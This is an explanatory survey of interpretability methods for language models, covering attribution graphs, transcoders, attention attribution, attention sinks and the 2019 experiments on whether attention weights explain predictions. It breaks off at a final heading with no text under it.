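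*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, an 18-layer research model is given the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and continues with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position in the acronym, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG". Colouring the prompt cannot show these intermediate steps. But the graph describes a modified copy of the model, so users need to know how the copy differs from the original.

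### A copy with readable parts

Feed-forward layers are the main obstacle to a readable graph. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and each layer contains a nonlinear function, so its output doesn't split neatly into shares for each input. A transcoder avoids both problems. It is a second network trained to produce the same output as a feed-forward layer from the same input, using only a few features at a time from a very large set.

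Each feature has two lists of numbers, an encoder and a decoder. The program multiplies the model's state by the encoder, entry by entry, and adds the products. If the total is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activity. Otherwise, the activity is zero. The program then multiplies the decoder by the activity and adds the result to the output. During training, one penalty grows with the gap between the transcoder's output and the real layer's, and another grows with the number and strength of active features. The two penalties conflict, so every transcoder is a compromise between matching the layer accurately and using few features.

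Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer but write to the output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. However, it could not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the longer graph did. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful to it, though easier to read.

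A replacement model uses transcoders in place of all the feed-forward layers. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the original predicted the right token but gave it a probability below 80%. Still, explaining the replacement model would be of little use for understanding the original if the two often predict different tokens.

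### Exact on one prompt only

Researchers therefore correct the copy for the prompt they want to explain. They run the original model, record the transcoders' error at each layer and token position, and add those errors back as constants. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it.

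The exact match doesn't support the explanation. A transcoder that always produced zero would match too, since the corrections would then contain the layer's whole output. The explanation's value depends on how much of that output comes from the corrections.

In the graph, the corrections appear as error nodes, which have arrows leading out but none leading in, and no meaningful label. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing error nodes from a related kind of feature circuit severely disrupts the model.

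### What an arrow means

With the attention weights and divisors fixed, the strength of an arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is a simple product:

*arrow from s to t = activity of s × effect on t per unit of activity*

The second factor adds up all the routes from the decoder of *s* to the encoder of *t* that go through the residual stream and attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, which have their own arrows.

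Suppose a "landmarks in Paris" feature at "Tower" has an activity of 3 and writes (1, 2) per unit of activity. One head at "in" attends to "Tower" with a weight of 0.5, and its OV part turns (1, 2) into (2, 1). A "say Paris" feature at "in" has the encoder (1, 1). Each unit of the landmarks feature's activity then adds 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5 to the "say Paris" feature's input, so the arrow between them has a strength of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If other features contribute 1.0 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input is 5.0, the sum of the arrows. In effect, the method repeats direct logit attribution at every feature instead of only at the output, so it includes the recall of a fact at "Tower", which direct logit attribution leaves out.

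A standard attribution graph leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. To explain why the model invented an answer, a user would need to know why these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictitious Michael Batkin.

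### How much of the graph is error

Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. To compute both, the program ignores the signs of the arrows' weights and rescales the weights of the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is a weighted average, across nodes, of the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

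Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature, 20% directly from a prompt token and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its own input from the prompt token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. That share is 0.80 for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.75 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.60, so the score is (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.60) ≈ 0.78.

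The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score because losses multiply along a path. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each step, only 59% of the influence still comes through features after five steps, so shorter paths raise the score. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

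In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four ways of limiting the number of active features in cross-layer transcoders. They trained all four on the same 36-layer open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts:

| How the limit works | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK: one limit for all layers together | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
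| JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK: one limit for a whole training batch | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK: the same limit in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Cross-Layer TopK does best because it can use more features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate, and fewer in the last layers. But even with this method, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which is far more than the differences between the four methods.

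### From the graph to the picture

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a pruning program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output along all paths and drops the weakest. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one acronym prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and pruning to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

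Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge similar features by hand into groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial "D" matters for this prompt, so researchers merge the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

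Supernodes can make a feature look more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore be an analyst's summary of many narrower features, and its members would change from prompt to prompt.

The simplified diagrams also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that respond to any arithmetic problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so a completeness score of 0.9 for a full graph doesn't apply to the simplified version that most readers see.

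Users can make their own graphs for some small open models. According to Neuronpedia, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library called circuit-tracer, which at first supported one Gemma and one Llama model and later Qwen3-4B. The research group EleutherAI wrote a separate library. Neuronpedia's viewer displays the graphs in a browser, where users can open each feature and pin groups of features.

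### What frozen attention hides

Neither score counts the frozen attention weights as missing, so a graph could score 1.0 on both without explaining why any head attended where it did. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts whose answer did not occur earlier in the text, so their averages are unlikely to reflect the worst cases.

When the answer does appear earlier in the prompt, the graph can be correct but almost useless. In one prompt, the writer loved visiting Aunt Sally, and the next sentence begins "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, a strong arrow leads from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" directly to the output "Sally". The arrow correctly shows that the model copied the name, but anyone could guess that from the prompt. The puzzle is why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to "sad" or "visiting",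 and the graph doesn't explain this because it takes the heads' attention as given.

The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph leads from the "B" in the list to the "B" in the answer and omits the step where the model picks out 1945. Even in the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word mainly affects where heads attend. They found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

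### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap with a method called QK attribution. The query and the key behind an attention score both come from the model's states. If each state is a sum of features, then multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

*score = sum over all pairs of (activity of query feature × activity of key feature × weight of the pair) + remainder*

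The query feature is active at the position the head attends from, and the key feature is active at the position it attends to. The weight of a pair depends on the directions of the two features and on the head's QK part. The remainder contains the terms that involve constant offsets or the part of a state that the features don't reproduce.

Here is a made-up score for the final "Aunt" reading from "Sally". At "Aunt", an "aunt or uncle" feature has an activity of 2 and a "sad mood" feature has an activity of 1. At "Sally", a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has an activity of 3 and an "end of sentence" feature has an activity of 1. The two family features have a pair weight of 0.4, the other two features have a pair weight of −0.5, and the cross pairs have a weight of 0. With a remainder of 0.3, the score is:

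*2 × 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 × (−0.5) + 0.3 = 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.2*

The family pair accounts for most of the score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions, because softmax compares them. If there is only one other position and it scores 0.2, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If it scores 4.2, "Sally" gets 12%, although none of the terms in the score for "Sally" has changed. A term that has the same value at every position has no effect on the weights, even if it is the largest on the list.

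A user can explain why the head attended more to "Sally" than to "sad" by subtracting the terms for "sad" from those for "Sally". This works because the ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Kamath and colleagues' method supplies the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they don't yet have an automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter. The lists can be very long, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs of features for each head.

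### Finding the heads behind an arrow

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so users first need to know which heads matter for a given arrow. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, the amount that each head contributes to the arrow from a source feature to a target feature:

*head loading = activity of source × activity of target × match × attention weight*

The match is how closely the source feature's direction, after the head's OV part transforms it, lines up with the target feature's direction. If the features' activities are 2 and 3, the match is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the loading is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. A second head with an attention weight of 0.9 but a match of 0.1 has a loading of only 0.54, because it carries much less of what the target responds to, even though it attends more strongly to the source.

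This calculation assumes that the information passes through only one head, but in a graph made with transcoders, two features may be many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can pass through one head or skip them all at each layer. That makes 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible routes, before counting the token positions in between.

Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. Each arrow then connects neighbouring layers, so no route can pass through two heads in a row without a feature in between. They had also tried putting features on the output of the attention layers, and replacing those layers with something like a transcoder, but in both cases errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. But autoencoders describe states without replacing the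 feed-forward layers, so the arrows through those layers are no longer exact sums and may hold only for inputs close to the prompt.

### "Aunt Sally" with attention included

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the two methods together show a chain of two attention steps. First, one set of heads attends from "Sally" to the preceding word, "Aunt". The strongest pairs are between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". These heads copy information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, where it becomes features for the name of an aunt or uncle.

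In the second step, other heads attend from the final "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores come partly from a general preference for names and partly from a specific match with names of aunts and uncles. These heads then copy "Sally" towards the output. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys, the model named other typical aunts instead, which supports this account.

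This is an induction mechanism like the one that continued the beetle's name, "Glenea anticepunctata", but it is more complicated than the usual description. With "Aunt Mary Sue", the model matches the second "Mary" with the token after the first "Mary" and, independently, matches names of aunts with each other. The mechanism also involves multiple heads. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads for their test, so a display that named one "aunt head" would be misleading.

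In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. They tend to attend to correct answers in any text, and do so more strongly when the context requires a choice. It is still unclear how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the earlier steps.

Sometimes the difference between two answers lies entirely in the attention heads, and a graph without heads would hide it. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, it answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". In both graphs, similar features at "banana" led to the answer, but one set of heads carried the information when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. Yellow and banana features raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, while red and banana features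 did the opposite. The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the one in the question.

### Replacing attention as well

Head loadings still use the model's own attention heads as units, and these may be as hard to interpret as its neurons. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that one head can do several unrelated jobs and that several heads can share one job, which they call attention superposition. They cite earlier work in which researchers could interpret fewer than 10% of the heads in GPT-2.

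Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) imitates an attention layer the way a transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer. It has thousands of very small heads that can each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at any token. Because each small head produces a single number, its activity splits exactly into contributions from earlier tokens, each an attention weight times a value. The interface shows this breakdown instead of the usual attention pattern.

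One small learned head in layer 5 continues earlier phrases that contained "you". In the original model, heads 0 and 7 of that layer share this function almost equally, so a ranked list of ordinary heads would show two partial contributors and no clear function. About 25% of the learned heads are spread across several original heads in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, three small learned heads carry the first number in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

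The small heads aren't fully independent. When He and colleagues gave each head a simpler QK part, accuracy dropped sharply, so they let groups of heads share a QK part instead. In Pythia, 64 heads share each QK part and so have the same attention pattern. Heads in a group differ only in what they copy, so a user can't take the pattern as evidence about any one head.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, then combined it with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could generate graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. In these graphs, circles are transcoder features and triangles are Lorsa heads. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, clicking a triangle also lists the single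 features and pairs of features that contributed most to the head's attention score.

This comes closest to the layered display from words to heads to features, because attention and feed-forward steps appear in the same graph. But its "heads" are new units trained to imitate attention, so a triangle doesn't correspond to a specific head in the model, such as head 7 of layer 21. The graph also contains errors from two imitations instead of one. Kamath and colleagues rejected a similar design because of such errors, so users should check how much of a graph is error nodes before reading the rest.

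### Changing the model instead

Researchers can also make the model itself easier to trace. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each attention head a gate for every pair of positions and trained the model to keep as few gates open as possible. A closed gate passes no information, whereas ordinary softmax gives every available position some weight. Whenever the model's predictions became worse than a set limit, the training automatically gave accuracy more priority.

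The sparse version of GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its possible attention connections, and that of OLMo-7B, a larger model, used 0.44%. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. On a task that involved copying a letter from a repeated string, it took 9 heads to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 for the ordinary GPT-2.

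Sparsity also simplifies attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carry 80% of the attribution from "large" features to the output "small" in the sparse GPT-2, while the ordinary model needs more than forty. This example is more favourable than average. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer connections between positions to reach 90% of the attribution. Calculating how heads contribute to the arrows in a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

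Someone who wants to understand ordinary GPT-2 can't rely on the sparse version, because the training may have changed how the model reaches its answers as well as how many heads it uses. Draye and colleagues consider their "opposite" circuit consistent with the one that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the match is loose, because "opposite" features acted in the queries in Claude and mainly in the keys in the sparse GPT-2. Draye and colleagues tested the attribution graphs only on GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute.

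OpenAI researchers applied the same idea to a model's weights. In a weight-sparse transformer, most of the connections between components are zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. Lin and colleagues describe a viewer for one such model, trained to write Python code. Users can follow the few connections into and out of each feed-forward neuron, but the viewer doesn't cover attention. A neuron can still have more than one meaning. For example, one is strongly positive for the keyword "for" and strongly negative for the function name "sorted", so the viewer labels the two directions separately. Lin and colleagues warn that the work hasn't been fully validated and advise caution in using it for research.

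Guide Labs built readable parts into a model from the start. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts that people can understand and to its training data. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, June 2026) announced a platform based on the model, open by invitation as a research preview. Clarity is unusual because its users can ask about the output of the model that is answering them, without a separately trained copy.

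The company's paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes attribution for groups of tokens, which suits questions about a phrase better than a separate graph for every token. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the serious objection that the concepts on the screen might look right without affecting the answer, because Guide Labs appears to train the model's internal activity to match labelled concepts. Guide Labs partly answers this by letting users amplify or suppress a concept to change the output. If that works reliably, the concept has some influence, but its share of influence on an unaltered answer could still differ from the share displayed.

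### Are features the model's real units?

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, even though the case for transcoders rests on the idea that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they compared the directions each feature reads from and writes to with those of each neuron. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

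Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder, but they are active far more often than the rest. In late layers, they account for over half of all feature activity. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. They are much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features are also the ones that reappear when researchers repeat the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. Of about 256,000 features, some 20,400 had a close match in the second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Widening the transcoder to a million features raised the number of matched features only to about 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

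They then compared how the layer's output and the transcoder's output change when the layer's input changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, just as high for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other features together. So the other features help reproduce the layer's output but contribute little to matching how that output changes with the input.

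These results weaken the claim that transcoder features are the model's real units. If a feature matches a neuron, a user can point to a part of the original model that does nearly the same thing. Otherwise, the label describes a pattern that was useful for imitating the layer, and a second training run might well have produced a different pattern. An interface could mark which features match a neuron or recur across runs, which would help users more than showing the arrows' values more precisely.

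Neurons aren't better in every respect, though. The match is closest when a neuron is strongly active, and at lower levels many neurons respond to a mixture of things. Neuron features are typically active only about a third as often as their neurons. Transcoders also separate some concepts that neurons blur. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner "red" features. A feature that is missing from a second run isn't necessarily meaningless, since there may be several good ways to divide up the same computation.

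Shabalin and Piotrowski worked mainly with transcoders that each cover one layer, whereas Anthropic's graphs use cross-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two small cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like any neuron. These features make the graphs short enough to read.

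## Experiments on whether attention weights explain an output

Every run of a language model produces attention weights but not features, so many tools show only the weights. Because the weights sum to 1, they look like shares of responsibility for the output. In 2019, three groups of researchers tested this interpretation by changing the weights and measuring the effect on the prediction. They mostly used small recurrent classifiers that few people would build today, so their numbers are only of historical interest. But they also disagreed about what an explanation has to achieve, which still matters for current tools.

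### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that process a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight, adds up the weighted lists and passes the sum to a classifier. Because each text has only one set of weights, a heatmap of them looks like a complete account of the decision.

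"Attention is not Explanation" tested models trained on seven classification datasets, including film reviews and hospital discharge notes, and on tasks such as answering questions about news articles. It ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word. The other used leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

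| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much higher for this model, which suggests that the BiLSTM causes much of the mismatch. The numbers that the attention layer receives from the BiLSTM at the position of "waste" also contain information about the surrounding words.

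Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score. When they shuffled the weights 100 times, the score typically moved by only 0.006.

"Attention is not Explanation" also searched systematically for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts in every dataset, the search found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. Discharge notes from diabetic patients were an exception, because a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

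Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth, and that many irrelevant words can lower a rank correlation. Gradients in particular are a doubtful standard for comparison. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared them with two methods that pass credit backwards through the model, using 60 failures of current language models. Gradients spread their scores more widely and led to a fix in 96.7% of cases, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

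### Removing what the model attends to most

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights rank the items entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how the network had processed the words earlier. Their models predicted star ratings for films, products and businesses, or the topic of a question. Serrano and Smith set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the last layer again.

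Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically attended over ten or fewer sentences. This is probably partly because documents repeat information. If three sentences in a question mention football, the model can still choose "Sports" after any one of them is removed.

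Removing a single item is hard to interpret when other items repeat the same information, so Serrano and Smith kept removing items until the decision changed. If attention ranked items well, removing them from highest attention to lowest should change the decision after few removals. This often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking items by gradient took fewer still. For each of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In some models, the decision didn't change until almost every item was gone, and a list of hundreds of words is too long to use as an explanation.

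Mixing information between words also made a large difference here. Models that combined each word only with its close neighbours changed their decisions much sooner than recurrent ones. Models with no mixing changed sooner still, and for them attention did at least as well as gradients. So attention weights can be a reasonable guide to the states a layer reads but a poor guide to the words shown above those states.

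### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but disputed the experiments with altered weights. To test whether the models needed attention at all, they first retrained each one with every word's weight fixed at the same value and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses positive cases or raises false alarms. On the two news datasets, F1 hardly moved, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets because, if a model does as well without learned weights, the small effect of shuffling them is no evidence about attention in general.

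They next trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary when no one tries to change them. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied widely between runs on discharge notes from patients without diabetes. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes.

The main objection was that Jain and Wallace had produced the alternative weights by detaching the weights from the part of the network that computes them and adjusting them separately for each text. A film review in their data has 179 words on average, and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights will give that number. Finding one doesn't show that any trained model would produce it.

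Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible across the whole dataset. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries that predicted as well as the originals, with average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For a given loss of agreement in the predictions, the weights diverged much less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering and sentence inference, where it failed to produce different weights.

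In a final test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a much simpler model that sees every word in isolation:

| F1 on each dataset | Original model | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia notes | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
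| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The anemia result is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to notes in which a few words indicate the condition. The learned weights therefore pick out words that are useful for the task and are not arbitrary.

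Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a heatmap offers "an explanation", and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make it false. This argument is good if the user only wants a plausible account, but weaker if the user wants to know what this particular model did. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for one true account cautious. The test with the simple model doesn't resolve this either, because it shows that the chosen words are informative to another model, not that the original relied on them.

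Jain and Wallace were right that a map of attention weights does not establish why a model made a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply refuted the stronger reading of the title *Attention is not Explanation*, that the weights mean nothing. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that developers can train a model whose attention maps understate its reliance on certain words, so users cannot assume that the maps are accurate.

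### Tests with a planted answer

None of these experiments had a known correct explanation to compare against. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created one by changing the data. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, so that nothing in the original text could predict it. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive, and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that predicts these labels well must be using the articles.

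The recurrent model was right more than 97% of the time. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so they would have received 7.9% of the attention if the model had spread it evenly. They received 8.6%, which is so close that someone looking for the trick in the heatmap would have missed it.

In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and those in the second half were irrelevant. In one training run, the model attended almost entirely to the informative articles, but over 11 runs they received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. With the halves swapped, the informative articles received 12.0% on average and the irrelevant ones 12.6%, although all the models were still more than 97% accurate.

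The task was not too hard for an explanation method. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. All but one selected the planted articles almost perfectly in the simpler version of the task, though they sometimes included irrelevant articles in the harder one.

The BiLSTM may well have carried information about the articles to other positions, where the attention layer used it. This could be a defense of attention, but it doesn't help a user who sees the weights displayed over words.

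### From one layer to thousands of heads

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers and that several of their assumptions fail for models that write text. In the 2019 classifiers, everything reached the output through one set of attention weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, and the 405-billion-parameter version has 16,128 in 126 layers. The residual stream also allows a token to matter a great deal without receiving any attention in a given layer.

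A classifier with five possible answers can also lose much of its input before its decision changes. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so almost any change might alter its choice. Serrano and Smith warned that their measure would be too coarse for such a model, and more recent studies measure changes in the probability of the output instead.

Mixing between positions caused much of the problem in the 2019 models, and it happens in every layer of a current model. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing, but its results can differ greatly from a simple average of the attention weights. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared explanations across a range of language models and found a squared correlation of at most 0.054 between rollout and average attention. Two tools could therefore both label a display "attention" and highlight almost unrelated words.

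### Attention sinks

In current models, a large share of attention goes to tokens that contribute very little content, which researchers call attention sinks. The usual sink is the first token, often a special marker that opens the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that this token receives almost 80% of all attention on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. Heads that give it at least 80% of their attention on average made up 46% of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

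Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head must attend to something even when it has nothing to copy. Barbero and colleagues show this in a Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This explains why weighting attention by the vectors it copies makes so much difference.

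The marker can be important even though attention copies little content from it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, then removed it. The models' loss on new text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so they could hardly predict the text. A deletion test would therefore rank the marker as extremely important, while a map of copied content would rank it near the bottom. Both rankings would be correct, because the model needs the marker to be present but doesn't get information about the topic from it. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep information from mixing too much between positions in deep models.

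Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where attention goes in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. About 60% went to sinks, which in this count include some newlines and the first 64 tokens of each passage. Of the rest, about half went to the current token and the 64 before it, and 18% went to content words further back. Most heads also performed several operations, and the typical head's most common one accounted for 23% of its attention outside the sinks.

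Hiding the first token, as many designers would want to do, can exaggerate a head's attention to the other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the opening marker, 0.04 to "Tower" and 0.01 to everything else. If the tool drops the marker and rescales, "Tower" gets 80%, and a head that is doing almost nothing appears to focus on the key word. The display should show how much attention it has left out.

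Tools can't identify sinks by position or punctuation alone. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can draw heavy attention and also gather information from the words before them. It suggests identifying sinks by their high attention weight and short value vector. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. If so, treating every sink as empty would sometimes hide real content.

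Some newer models have much weaker sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a learned gate that can scale down a head's output, which removed the sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Attention maps from these models should be easier to read, but a head can attend strongly to "Tower" while its gate is nearly closed, so a display that leaves out the gate would again overstate the head's contribution.

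### Attention and its rivals on current models

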